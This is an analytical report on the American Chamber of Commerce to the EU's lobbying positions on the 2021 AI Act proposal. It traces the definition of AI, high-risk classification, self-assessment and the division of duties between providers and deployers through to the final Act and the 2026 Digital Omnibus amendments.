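# AmCham EU's positions on the European Commission's 2021 AI Act proposal

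## AmCham EU, the Commission's proposal and the papers

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for a larger group of uses that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and leaves most other uses alone. The American Chamber of Commerce to the European Union (AmCham EU), a business association in Brussels, supported this risk-based design from the start. It also wanted a narrower definition of AI, a more targeted high-risk category, checks that companies could carry out themselves, and more duties for the organisations that use AI systems.

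### The organisation and its members

AmCham EU grew out of the Common Market Panel, which the American chamber in Belgium formed in 1962, and became an independent organisation in 2003/2004, according to its *About us* page. Its members include large American companies, law firms and public affairs consultancies. The terms on its *Join us* page limit non-US corporations to 10% of the membership.

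AmCham EU represents companies from many industries, not only technology. Its *Annual report 2023* (2024) gives membership as a record 168 and lists committee chairs from 3M, Pfizer and UPS as well as IBM and Microsoft. Many members presumably buy more AI than they sell. So when AmCham EU asked for more duties on the organisations that use AI systems, it was speaking for members that would take on those duties as well as others that would be relieved of them.

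In a slide presentation, AmCham EU (2020) said it had 14 committees, four task forces and an Executive Council, and that it aimed to become "the most valued lobbying force in the EU". Member companies sit on the committees and working groups that form its official positions, and a permanent secretariat coordinates the work. AmCham EU's September 2020 and November 2022 papers on AI name no member company, so readers cannot tell which members pressed for which request.

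AmCham EU's Digital Economy Committee handled AI. *Annual report 2021* (2022) lists Jean-Marc Leclerc of IBM as the committee's chair, as does the report for 2023. Jeremy Rollison of Microsoft was vice-chair in October 2021, according to *Trust, cooperation and optimism* (2021), AmCham EU's write-up of its yearly digital conference. Jens-Henrik Jeppesen of Workday, the committee's issue lead for AI in March 2022, argued for amending the proposal in the article *Regulating artificial intelligence to promote innovation* (2022).

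Workday sells software that companies use to manage their personnel. Annex III of the AI Act lists sensitive areas and uses that can make a system high-risk. Employment is one of those areas, and its entries include software for filtering job applications and evaluating workers. Whether a particular Workday product falls under them depends on what it is for, but the company clearly had a stake in which systems counted as high-risk. Jeppesen's 2022 arguments draw on business software of the kind Workday sells, but AmCham EU had already made several of the same requests in 2020, before there was a proposal to amend.

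### From proposal to law

A Commission proposal is the first of several versions of an EU law. It goes to the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states meet under a presidency that rotates every six months, and to the European Parliament, whose members do the detailed work in committees. Each settles on its own amended version. Their negotiators then meet the Commission in closed talks, known as trilogues, to agree on a single text, which both institutions must adopt. According to the timeline in IAPP's *Contentious areas in the EU AI Act trilogues*, an analysis from an association of privacy professionals, the Council settled its position on the AI Act in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023, when the trilogues began. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023. An interest group can try to change the text at each of these stages, and the dates of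 AmCham EU's papers closely match them.

### The Commission's proposal

The proposal covered only software that met its legal definition of an "AI system". The Commission divided these systems into four levels of risk.

| Level of risk | Treatment in the 2021 proposal | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Ban | Social scoring by public authorities |
| High | Sale and use only if the system meets detailed requirements | Filtering job applications, credit scoring, safety components of machinery |
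| Limited | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI | Chatbots, deepfakes |
| Minimal | No new duties, only voluntary codes of conduct | Spam filters, video games |

Most of AmCham EU's requests concern the high-risk level. Systems at that level must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Meeting these requirements takes staff and paperwork, so it matters a great deal which systems they apply to.

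An AI system could be high-risk because of its link to a regulated product or because its use was listed in Annex III. The product route covered AI that was itself a product under existing EU safety law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, but only if the product already needed a check by an outside body. Annex III dealt mainly with stand-alone software and had eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and democratic processes. The Commission listed particular uses in each area and kept the power to add more within those areas.

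A system's intended purpose determined whether it fell under one of those uses. The intended purpose was the use that the company behind the system stated in the instructions, sales material or technical documentation. A program that ranks documents would face no special requirements if it were sold for sorting invoices, but it would be a high-risk AI system if it were sold for ranking job applicants, even if the code were nearly the same.

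The company that states an AI system's intended purpose is normally the provider, meaning the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The proposal placed most of the duties on the provider, which had to make sure the system met the requirements, have it checked before sale, register it if it came under Annex III, and monitor its performance afterwards.

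In the proposal, a "user" was an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. The final law calls this role the "deployer", which is clearer because "user" never meant the person affected by the system. If a bank scores loan applicants with software it has bought, the bank is the user, and the applicant is neither user nor provider. Users had fewer duties than providers. They had to follow the provider's instructions, make sure their input data was relevant, monitor the system and keep its logs.

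The proposal's scope article, which the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* working paper reprints for national comments, covered providers from inside or outside the Union. It also covered providers and users abroad when the output of their system was used in the Union. An American software company with European customers would therefore fall under the law even if it had no office in Europe.

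The Commission borrowed this arrangement from product safety. Since 2008 the EU has had a general model for laws on goods such as toys, lifts and machinery, the New Legislative Framework. It works roughly like this:

- The law states what a product must achieve, in fairly general terms.
- European standards bodies write the technical detail. A manufacturer that follows one of these harmonised standards benefits from a legal presumption that its product meets the matching requirements.
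- Before sale, the product goes through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the requirements. For some products the manufacturer does this itself (self-assessment, or "internal control" in the legal text). For others an authorised outside organisation, a notified body, has to do it (third-party assessment).
- The manufacturer puts the CE mark on the product, and national authorities police the market from then on.

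In the AI Act the provider takes the manufacturer's place, and the Commission proposed self-assessment for most of the systems in Annex III. The model suits AI inside a machine reasonably well. Jeppesen doubted that it suits stand-alone software, which its makers update constantly and customers often configure themselves, and where the main worry is fundamental rights rather than physical safety. He would have preferred rules about the process of developing and using such systems. This criticism of the proposal's structure goes further than most of what AmCham EU put in its official papers.

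### The papers in order

AmCham EU's involvement began with the Commission's February 2020 White Paper on AI, which set out options for a law. AmCham EU's *Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is its completed questionnaire, filed on 14 June 2020, the last day of the consultation, to tell the Commission which of those options American business could accept. The stored copy does not show most of the ticked boxes, so the usable evidence is the written answers, each at most 500 characters long. There AmCham EU wrote that existing legislation would often be enough, perhaps with clearer guidance, but that some high-risk applications might need new law. It also submitted the *Supporting document to the consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) to give members room for more detail.

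Three months later the Commission was collecting comments on its roadmap, a short outline of the planned legislation. AmCham EU (2020) responded on 10 September 2020, asking for a law limited to high-risk applications and to problems that existing legislation did not already cover. This response is the fullest statement of its views from before the proposal.

AmCham EU published its welcoming statement, *EU proposes first-ever legal framework on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), when the proposal came out in April 2021. The statement was meant to give general support while member companies studied the text, and it contains no requests for amendments.

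AmCham EU responded to the proposal in detail in a first position paper in July 2021. It later drew up a set of "key amendments" on core parts of the law, but does not say when. *AI Act updated position* (2022) mentions both documents in a sentence of its introduction, but searches turned up neither text. The legal news site JD Supra reported that the Commission had received 304 responses when its feedback period closed on 6 August 2021, and the July paper may be among them. Without the two texts, AmCham EU's position in the first months after the proposal has to be reconstructed from earlier and later documents, chiefly the roadmap response of September 2020 and Jeppesen's article of March 2022.

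The article is the better guide of the two. Jeppesen wrote it to explain AmCham EU's view of the proposal to general readers while the Council and the Parliament were still working on their versions. He ended by referring readers to the organisation's position paper on the AI Act, which, given the known dates, must have been the July 2021 paper. The article therefore probably follows that paper's main points, but it is a signed article of only a page or two, and the paper may well have included requests that the article omits.

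The updated position of November 2022 is the most complete document in the series. AmCham EU wrote it to influence the Council and the Parliament while both were amending the text, and the Council adopted its version the following month. The paper covers six topics: the definition of AI, general-purpose AI, the high-risk category, the requirements for high-risk systems, the division of duties between providers and users, and self-assessment. It is a poor guide to AmCham EU's views in July 2021 because AmCham EU wrote part of it in response to later events. The Commission's proposal did not mention general-purpose AI, which can serve many purposes and be built into other systems. According to AmCham EU, the subject became a major theme during the negotiations, and the French Presidency of the Council proposed provisions on it in May 2022.

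AmCham EU addressed its list of priorities for the trilogues, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), to the negotiators in July 2023, a month after the talks began. In the summary, the only part available, AmCham EU asked for a tight definition of "high-risk" that would avoid overlaps with other legislation, and for harmonised and predictable enforcement. After the political agreement, AmCham EU issued a short statement, *Balancing the AI Act* (2023), which called the deal a critical milestone and urged legislators to keep innovation at the forefront in the remaining technical meetings.

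### What AmCham EU welcomed

Although AmCham EU had objections, it supported much of the proposal. In April 2021 it backed the Commission's aims of encouraging trusted AI and creating a single harmonised approach across the EU. It also welcomed the risk-based approach, which it had called for before the proposal. A year later, Jeppesen described the text as "carefully crafted, well thought-out and comprehensive" and a good basis for the legislative process. He particularly praised the scale of risk and the reliance on self-assessment.

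Such compliments are routine in lobbying. The November 2022 paper offers firmer evidence, because in it AmCham EU defended parts of the Commission's text against other people's amendments. It found the requirements for high-risk systems sensible on the whole, though too prescriptive in places. On two of its six points, it asked the Council and the Parliament to return to or keep the Commission's proposal, which placed no obligations on AI tools without a particular intended purpose and did not require third-party assessment for the uses in Annex III. AmCham EU did not call for the proposal's withdrawal in any of the available papers.

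AmCham EU asked for amendments, but some of them were large. The Act does not cover systems outside its definition of AI, and very few of its detailed requirements apply to systems outside the high-risk category.

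## What should count as AI and as high-risk

### The definition of an AI system

The Commission's 2021 definition of an AI system had two parts, and software had to satisfy both. Under Article 3(1), the software had to be able to generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions, in pursuit of objectives set by humans. Its developers also had to have used at least one of the techniques in Annex I of the proposal, which fell into three groups:

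- machine learning, including deep learning
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods

Many methods in the last group are much older than the current AI industry. Under the proposed definition, a retailer forecasting demand with a regression or a haulier planning routes with an optimisation program would have been using an AI system. Jeppesen complained in March 2022 that the definition included "software and tools not normally associated with AI". He gave no examples, but statistical and optimisation software fits the complaint best.

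In November 2022 AmCham EU asked the Council and the Parliament to use the definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries that adopted a recommendation on AI in 2019. AmCham EU considered the Commission's definition broader than the OECD's and worried that amendments from members of the Parliament would broaden it further.

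The case for a broad definition is that the technique behind a decision doesn't matter to the person affected. A person turned down by a bank because of a biased credit score is no better off if the score came from a forty-year-old formula rather than a neural network. A definition that depends on technique also gives companies a reason to choose or relabel their techniques to avoid the law. The Commission wanted a definition that was as technology-neutral and future-proof as possible, although a list of techniques fits that aim poorly.

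A broad definition would also have placed little burden on most companies. The retailer's forecast would have counted as AI, but as minimal-risk AI with no new duties. The definition mattered mainly for software with a use listed in Annex III, and AmCham EU's complaint is stronger there. A bank could have needed the full set of documents and checks for a scorecard it had used for decades.

Whether the OECD's definition would have solved this problem is doubtful. The wording of the four main texts differs as follows:

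| Text | What the system does | Techniques | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | No list | Varying levels |
| Commission proposal, 2021 | Generates content, predictions, recommendations or decisions | At least one from Annex I | Not mentioned |
| Council position, December 2022 | Infers how to achieve objectives and produces outputs | Machine learning, or logic- and knowledge-based approaches | "Elements of autonomy" |
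| Final Act, 2024 | Infers how to generate outputs from its input | No list in the article | Varying levels |

The Commission had taken over most of the OECD's sentence and added Annex I as a further condition, which could only narrow the set of systems covered. A regression that predicts loan defaults meets the OECD's 2019 definition because it is a machine-based system that makes predictions for a human purpose. The Commission had also added "content" to the outputs and left out autonomy, and both changes supported AmCham EU's case. But "varying levels" of autonomy include very low ones, so restoring that phrase would have excluded little. Following the OECD would mostly have removed the explicit mention of statistics and left companies and courts to argue about it, so it would not have produced the "clear and unambiguous" definition AmCham EU had asked for.

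The Council narrowed the definition differently. According to Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers*, the Presidency's July 2022 draft kept the OECD's basic concepts but refocused the definition on machine learning and knowledge-based approaches. It left out statistical and optimisation methods. AmCham EU later praised the Czech Presidency for tightening the definition and aligning it with the OECD's, treating the two as one change, but the tightening came from a restriction that the OECD text does not contain. DOT Europe (2021), an association of online companies, had asked for something closer to that restriction when it proposed excluding purely statistical and linear programming systems.

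The final Act's definition has no list of techniques. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some level of autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" and that may, but need not, adapt after deployment. This is very close to the definition the OECD adopted in November 2023, during the trilogues. AmCham EU therefore got the alignment with the OECD that it wanted, although the OECD adopted this text after AmCham EU made its request. Slides for a hearing of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee list legal certainty, international convergence and flexibility for new technology as the three principles behind the definition. Certainty and flexibility are hard to combine, and most of the difficulty now lies in interpreting the word "infers". Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems that only carry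 out rules written entirely by people.

The Commission's non-binding guidelines on the definition, first published in February 2025, partly address the original complaint. They exclude basic data processing, classical heuristics, simple predictions such as those based on an average, and some well-established optimisation methods, including linear and logistic regression. Excluding logistic regression is awkward because lenders commonly use it for credit scoring, which is on the Annex III list. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) refer back to the 2025 guidelines for the definition and do not resolve this problem.

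Optimisation methods still appear in the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the first set of amendments to the Act, lists codes for the types of system a notified body is competent to assess. One code covers AI systems "based on search and optimisation". The code does not widen the definition of AI, but it would have no purpose unless some of these systems met that definition. The legal definition is probably narrower than the Commission's 2021 version, but companies have to rely on a recital and non-binding guidelines to know by how much.

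### AmCham EU's test for high-risk systems

A narrower definition does nothing for a company whose product is plainly AI. What matters to that company is whether the product is high-risk.

In its September 2020 response, AmCham EU wrote that the same application, used for the same purpose, could pose different risks depending on how a business built it into its operations. It therefore wanted any assessment to consider the specific use rather than a broad class of application or technology, and to reflect how likely and how severe the harm would be. The Commission partly met this request by listing uses instead of technologies in Annex III. But a system whose intended purpose matched an entry counted as high-risk regardless of how likely it was to cause harm.

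Jeppesen objected to this in March 2022, when he wrote that the category should not take in uses without material risks. By November AmCham EU had drafted an alternative. It called the descriptions in Annex III "very general and vague" and proposed that a system should be high-risk only if it met both of these criteria:

- **Influence:** the system acts or decides autonomously, or significantly determines or influences actions or decisions.
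- **Actual risk:** those actions or decisions involve actual risks to fundamental rights, health or safety.

AmCham EU wanted this wording in both Article 6(3) and Annex III. The Commission's proposal had no Article 6(3), so AmCham EU was evidently working from a later draft.

AmCham EU expected an overly broad high-risk category to discourage companies from developing and using AI where there was little or no risk, and to make enforcement less effective because authorities would have more systems to deal with. The first effect is plausible, but AmCham EU gave no estimate of how many harmless systems Annex III would cover or what compliance would cost. A narrower category would give authorities fewer systems to supervise, but they would also have to check whether companies that claim to be outside it are right.

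The main objection to AmCham EU's criteria is that a provider would judge before sale whether its own product was risky, and would save money by deciding that it was not. A mistake might be discovered only after someone had been harmed. European Digital Rights and other civil society groups raised this objection in September 2023 against similar filters then under negotiation, and asked legislators to restore the Commission's wording. AmCham EU does not say in its paper who would apply its criteria or check the result.

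AmCham EU wanted the designation of high-risk systems to be both "targeted" and "predictable", but a test of actual risk is less predictable than a list. A provider can check whether Annex III includes recruitment, but to know whether a system involves actual risks, it would need to know who will use the system, on whom, and with what safeguards. AmCham EU argued in the same paper that providers selling to other businesses often cannot see how their systems perform once customers have them. The word "actual" also sets no threshold, so even a small risk would be enough if the test were read literally. The 2022 criteria omit the probability and severity of harm, which AmCham EU had stressed in 2020.

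### The Council's filter and the final Article 6(3)

The Council adopted its position the following month. Under that position, Annex III systems would be high-risk unless their output was "purely accessory" to the decision or action and therefore unlikely to lead to a significant risk. This resembles AmCham EU's influence criterion, but AmCham EU would have required a system to meet two conditions before it became high-risk, whereas the Council treated every listed use as high-risk and allowed an exception. The Commission was to specify later when output counted as accessory.

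The Parliament's June 2023 position was closer to the actual-risk criterion. A listed system would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have to notify the national authority, which would have three months to object.

In the final law, legislators kept the Council's starting point. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that does not pose a significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions, and ties the exemption to four kinds of task. The system must be intended to do at least one of the following:

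- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that is relevant to one of the listed uses

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it would otherwise qualify for one of these exemptions. As in EU data protection law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or economic situation.

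The provider decides whether an exemption applies, as critics had feared, but it has less to decide than it would have had under AmCham EU's criteria. In its 2026 draft guidelines, the European Commission says that the four conditions for exemption are exhaustive and that there is no separate assessment of whether a system is risky. It also wants the conditions read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. This makes classification more predictable but leaves less room for the case-by-case judgement that AmCham EU had sought since 2020. A provider cannot get a ranking tool exempted by showing that it is harmless, however good the evidence, while a system that does only preparatory work can be exempt even if some risk remains.

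The profiling rule is further still from AmCham EU's request because it applies regardless of how much influence or risk is involved. During the trilogues, DOT Europe (2023) argued that profiling should make a system high-risk only when it had significant legal effects on individuals. In an example from the Commission's draft guidelines, an employer uses a system to spot departures from its past recruitment decisions, a use that would normally qualify for an exemption. If the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews, it is profiling them and loses the exemption.

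### Two recruitment tools

Suppose one company sells recruiters a tool that ranks job applicants, and another sells them a tool that only puts applicants' CVs into a standard format. Both tools use machine learning.

| Version | Ranking tool | Reformatting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | High-risk | Probably high-risk, as there is no exemption |
| AmCham EU's criteria, November 2022 | High-risk if the ranking involves actual risks | Not high-risk |
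| Council position, December 2022 | High-risk, as a ranking is not "purely accessory" | Not high-risk |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | High-risk if it poses a significant risk | Not high-risk, subject to notification |
| Final Act | Always high-risk, as it profiles applicants | Not high-risk, but the provider must document its assessment and register the system |

The reformatting tool supports AmCham EU's complaint about the proposal. It does not affect who gets an interview, and it is hard to see how applicants would benefit from treating it like the ranking tool. Every later version would have excluded it from the high-risk category. AmCham EU's criteria differ most from the final law on the ranking tool. Because that tool clearly influences decisions, its provider could have avoided the high-risk category under those criteria only by arguing that its particular product, perhaps after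 careful testing for bias, involved no actual risk, an argument the final Act does not allow.

Under the draft guidelines, converting file formats or sorting degrees into standard categories without weighting them may count as preparatory work, but producing a competence profile that affects who is shortlisted does not. A program that writes job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter supplies the tasks and required qualifications, but high-risk if it works out the qualifications itself, because qualifications help determine who can get the job.

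A provider also cannot easily avoid the rules by splitting a product. If the reformatting tool feeds the ranking tool as part of one system, the Commission would assess them together and treat the whole system as high-risk. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself change the classification. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service does not change it either if the provider's marketing promotes that use.

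According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing for employers, the profiling rule excludes a substantial proportion of personnel software from the exemptions. Companies that sell such software, such as Workday, therefore gained less from Article 6(3) than its four exemptions might suggest.

### The Digital Omnibus and the dates now in force

The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, an article by the compliance software company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended the consultation from 23 June to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not bind the courts. The Commission can also change parts of the law itself by adding or modifying exemptions in Article 6(3) and, under certain conditions, by adding or removing uses in Annex III.

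In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would delay the high-risk rules and simplify parts of the AI Act. AmCham EU welcomed the later dates as a tangible improvement. The Commission also proposed that providers would no longer have to register an Annex III system in an EU database if they decide under Article 6(3) that it is not high-risk.

Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the Council and the Parliament removed or narrowed several of the Commission's simplifications, in line with concerns from the EU's data protection authorities. In April 2026, AmCham EU and 14 other associations responded with the *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which asked legislators to return to the Commission's proposal and exempt these systems from registration. It argued that this would reduce disproportionate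 burdens on companies and authorities and preserve the Act's risk-based approach.

There is a reasonable case for that view, since the systems concerned are by definition not high-risk. But providers make that decision themselves. Without a register, an authority would have no simple way to find the systems providers had exempted, and self-classification would be much harder to check.

The European Parliament and Council kept registration in the adopted text, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but they deleted two items from the information that providers must submit: a list of the member states where the system is available, and a short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk. Providers must still name the exemption they rely on, so the public will see which exemption a company has claimed but not its reasons. Providers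 must also document their full assessment, which national authorities can request.

The Omnibus also narrowed the other route into the high-risk category, through regulated products. An AI component now counts as a safety component only if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, not if it serves only convenience or performance. The joint statement had supported a Parliament amendment that would have regulated AI in a wide range of regulated products mainly through the laws on those products, but the final text does this only for machinery.

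The amendments, published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They moved the start of the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A ranking tool on the market before 2 December 2027 will not have to meet the requirements unless its design changes significantly after that date. A tool intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

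## Who should check high-risk systems and who should answer for them

### How the proposal had high-risk systems checked

Once a system counts as high-risk, much of the cost of complying depends on who has to check it. Under the Commission's proposal most providers of Annex III systems would have done this themselves, roughly as follows:

1. The provider sets up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI systems, and a process for managing risks.
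2. It writes technical documentation on the system's purpose, design choices, training data and test results.
3. It checks the procedures, the documentation and its plan for monitoring the system after sale against the Act's requirements or a harmonised standard.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.
5. It monitors the system after sale, reports serious incidents, and repeats the assessment if it substantially modifies the system.

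A provider did not have to show the documentation to anyone outside the company before sale, although authorities could ask for it later. A provider that gave authorities false or misleading information risked a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover.

AI in products such as medical devices would go through the outside check those products already needed. Among the uses in Annex III, only remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, could require a check by a notified body, and providers could avoid this check by applying harmonised standards once these existed. The Commission hoped to have the standards ready before the law applied. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, the legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) therefore concluded that notified bodies set up specifically for the AI Act might never be needed.

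### AmCham EU's case for self-assessment

In September 2020, AmCham EU wrote that the Commission "should not impose ex-ante conformity assessment for AI systems" (assessment before sale) because it could become a barrier to market entry. Two years later, AmCham EU defended a proposed law that would make this assessment compulsory.

This is less of a reversal than it seems. In 2020 AmCham EU evidently used "conformity assessment" to mean an outside check, because in the next sentence it supported self-assessment before launch, followed by market surveillance. In June 2020 it had already proposed to the Commission "self-checking prior to launch" and investigations where problems were suspected. The Commission's proposal included both elements, but called the self-check a conformity assessment and added a declaration and a CE mark. The one real difference was that the September 2020 response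 assigned the self-assessment to "entities using high-risk applications", whereas the Commission assigned it to providers. AmCham EU did not contest this in 2022.

By then AmCham EU was more concerned about members of the Parliament who wanted outside assessment for every use in Annex III. It argued that this would hamper innovation without building trust, and that assessors would struggle with such a wide variety of applications. Jeppesen had argued in March 2022 that companies providing software as an online service release improvements frequently and would have to wait for an assessor to approve them. This would delay products from reaching the market and could overburden the assessment bodies, Jeppesen said.

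AmCham EU's argument about updates is weaker than it looks, because the proposal required a new assessment only if a change affected the system's compliance or its intended purpose. A provider could fix a bug or redesign a screen without a new assessment, though retraining the model might well require one. AmCham EU also gave no estimate of how long outside assessment would take or what it would cost.

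The shortage of assessors was a better argument against requiring outside assessment. Mökander, Axente and colleagues noted in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021) that expertise in auditing AI was still being developed. When the European Parliament and Council amended the Act in 2026, they cited delays in setting up national conformity assessment frameworks as one reason compliance had proved harder than expected. Outside assessment for all Annex III systems would have added to the backlog. But a shortage justifies phasing in outside checks rather than ruling them out permanently, and few firms will train assessors if hardly any providers have to hire them.

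### The case against self-assessment

As with classification, a provider has a financial interest in a favourable result. Wörsdörfer's (2023) economic-ethics analysis, *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act*, called for mandatory third-party audits of all high-risk systems. It also acknowledged that notified bodies charge the companies they assess and so have a reason to please them. Sending every provider to a notified body would therefore not by itself secure an independent judgement.

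Mökander and colleagues saw advantages in both internal and external audits. Internal auditors can examine how a company develops a system and influence its design early on, while outside auditors often lack that access. But internal audits carry a greater risk of collusion, and the public would not learn how a provider had concluded that it complied. Among other remedies, they proposed requiring providers to publish more about the assessment, including design trade-offs. This would have met part of the objection to internal audits without making companies wait for an outside assessor.

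Critics also objected to the standards that providers would use to assess their own products. CEN and CENELEC, the private organisations expected to write them, draw heavily on industry representatives. Consumer groups often lack the money and technical experience to take part, and the European Parliament has no binding veto over the standards. Providers could in theory interpret the legal requirements for themselves, but following a standard is cheaper and safer. For this reason, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius described standardisation as "arguably where the real rule-making in the Draft AI Act will occur".

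AmCham EU did not address this objection in its 2022 paper. Its 2020 answer was market surveillance after sale, which works only if authorities have enough staff. According to Wörsdörfer, the Commission expected enforcement to require between one and 25 extra full-time staff at member state level. That is very few for a system that relies on finding companies' mistakes after the fact.

### Article 43 in the final law

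AmCham EU got what it asked for on assessment. By May 2023, in the European Parliament's *DRAFT Compromise Amendments on the Draft Report* (2023), the recital that members of the Parliament had wanted to amend mentioned third-party assessments only "when so required". Article 43 of the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), prescribes self-assessment for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment. A company that makes a tool for ranking job applicants will therefore check it without a notified body.

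Biometric systems are the exception. Their providers may choose between self-assessment and a notified body if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt in place of those standards. Otherwise, including when neither exists, they must use a notified body.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law, so self-assessment there is not guaranteed to last. It must first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. AmCham EU's argument about assessors therefore remains relevant to any such change.

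The requirements against which providers must check their Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) advised businesses to treat the amendments mainly as extra time to comply, not a material relaxation of their obligations.

*The European Union’s AI Act*, a Cambridge University Press chapter, warns that many key provisions of the final law "delegate critical regulatory tasks largely to AI providers themselves".

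### Flexible requirements and the dispute over training data

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for high-risk systems, from risk management to cybersecurity. In 2022 AmCham EU considered some of them too prescriptive or unrealistic, but did not identify which. It wanted wording general enough to fit very different systems and leave room for harmonised standards.

Article 10 of the Commission's proposal required training, validation and testing data to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. Mökander and colleagues doubted that a dataset could be completely free of errors, and warned that companies would treat unworkable rules as a box-ticking exercise. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius read the proposal more generously, because its preamble said that data had to meet these standards only "sufficiently" and in view of the system's purpose.

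AmCham EU had suggested a different approach in September 2020. Companies would make reasonable efforts on data quality, while the law would focus on testing a system's outputs, since these determine its effect on people. Developers would run the model on benchmark datasets and show that its outputs were within an acceptable range.

For a ranking tool, this could mean running a standard set of applications through it and comparing the scores of men and women. Such a test can detect bias whatever its cause, and the vendor does not have to show anyone its training data. But it can detect only what the benchmark covers. If none of the test applicants has taken parental leave, the test will not reveal that the tool gives such people lower scores. Examining the training data might reveal the problem and would also help the vendor correct it. The two methods work best together, and the Commission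 had proposed both.

Legislators kept the requirements that data be free of errors and complete, but softened them. Under the final Article 10, data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". This is close to AmCham EU's 2020 wording, "reasonable efforts". AmCham EU also wanted rules on outputs to replace those on training data, but legislators did not make that change. As far as the system's purpose requires, the data must also take account of the place where the system will be used, despite AmCham EU's 2020 warning that retraining systems on European data would make them worse.

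Article 9 of the final law also refers to "an appropriate balance in implementing the measures" that fulfil the requirements. In 2022, AmCham EU praised an amendment with almost the same wording, though it did not claim to have written the amendment.

Flexible wording is a problem for companies too, because it gives providers little guidance until standards fill in the detail, and the standards are late. The European Parliament and Council gave that delay as another reason for the unexpectedly heavy compliance burden.

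### Who should answer for a system that the customer configures

Jeppesen objected that the proposal treated AI systems like lifts, even though business customers often customise an AI system themselves and decide how it interacts with data they control. A lift manufacturer, by contrast, finishes its product, hands it over with instructions and has a fairly good idea of what it will do.

DIGITALEUROPE (2021), another industry association, argued similarly in August 2021 that only the user could in practice manage many of the obligations, and that a provider could not reasonably foresee every use of its system.

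In November 2022, AmCham EU proposed assigning each duty to the party able to carry it out at that stage of the system's life. Providers would have to give clear instructions on using the system and managing its data. Users would be responsible for following those instructions and using the system appropriately. AmCham EU also wanted to let the parties allocate obligations by contract. In 2020 it had gone further, proposing that an operator that had further trained a system should take on any legal obligations for it in place of the original producer.

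Giving users more duties does not necessarily reduce protection. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, who did not side with industry on self-assessment, criticised the proposal for placing too few human oversight duties on users. Users only had to follow the provider's instructions, so if those were lax, a user could supervise the system poorly without breaking the law.

Letting the parties assign responsibility by contract is harder to defend. In its comments, collected in the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), Belgium asked whether they could do this and saw a danger that all responsibilities would then pass to the user. A large software company usually writes the terms and a small customer accepts them, so the customer may have to answer for a model it cannot inspect or change. AmCham EU's two principles conflict here. If duties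 follow ability, a contract should not be able to move them to a party that cannot carry them out, but AmCham EU proposed no limit to prevent this.

### A customised recruitment tool

Suppose an employer buys a tool that ranks job applicants, raises the weight given to continuous employment and retrains the tool on ten years of its own hiring decisions. The tool then starts to rank women lower. In AmCham EU's view, the employer should answer for this because it chose the weights and supplied the records, which the vendor may never have seen. A critic would reply that the employer cannot tell whether the fault lies in its records or in the vendor's original model, and could not repair the model anyway. Both arguments could be right about the same tool, so a fair rule has to distinguish between the kinds of changes an employer makes.

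The Commission's proposal already did this to some extent, since a user that substantially modified a high-risk system or changed its intended purpose would become its provider. Jeppesen's description of the proposal is therefore more accurate for users who configure a system in ordinary ways than for those who extensively rebuild it.

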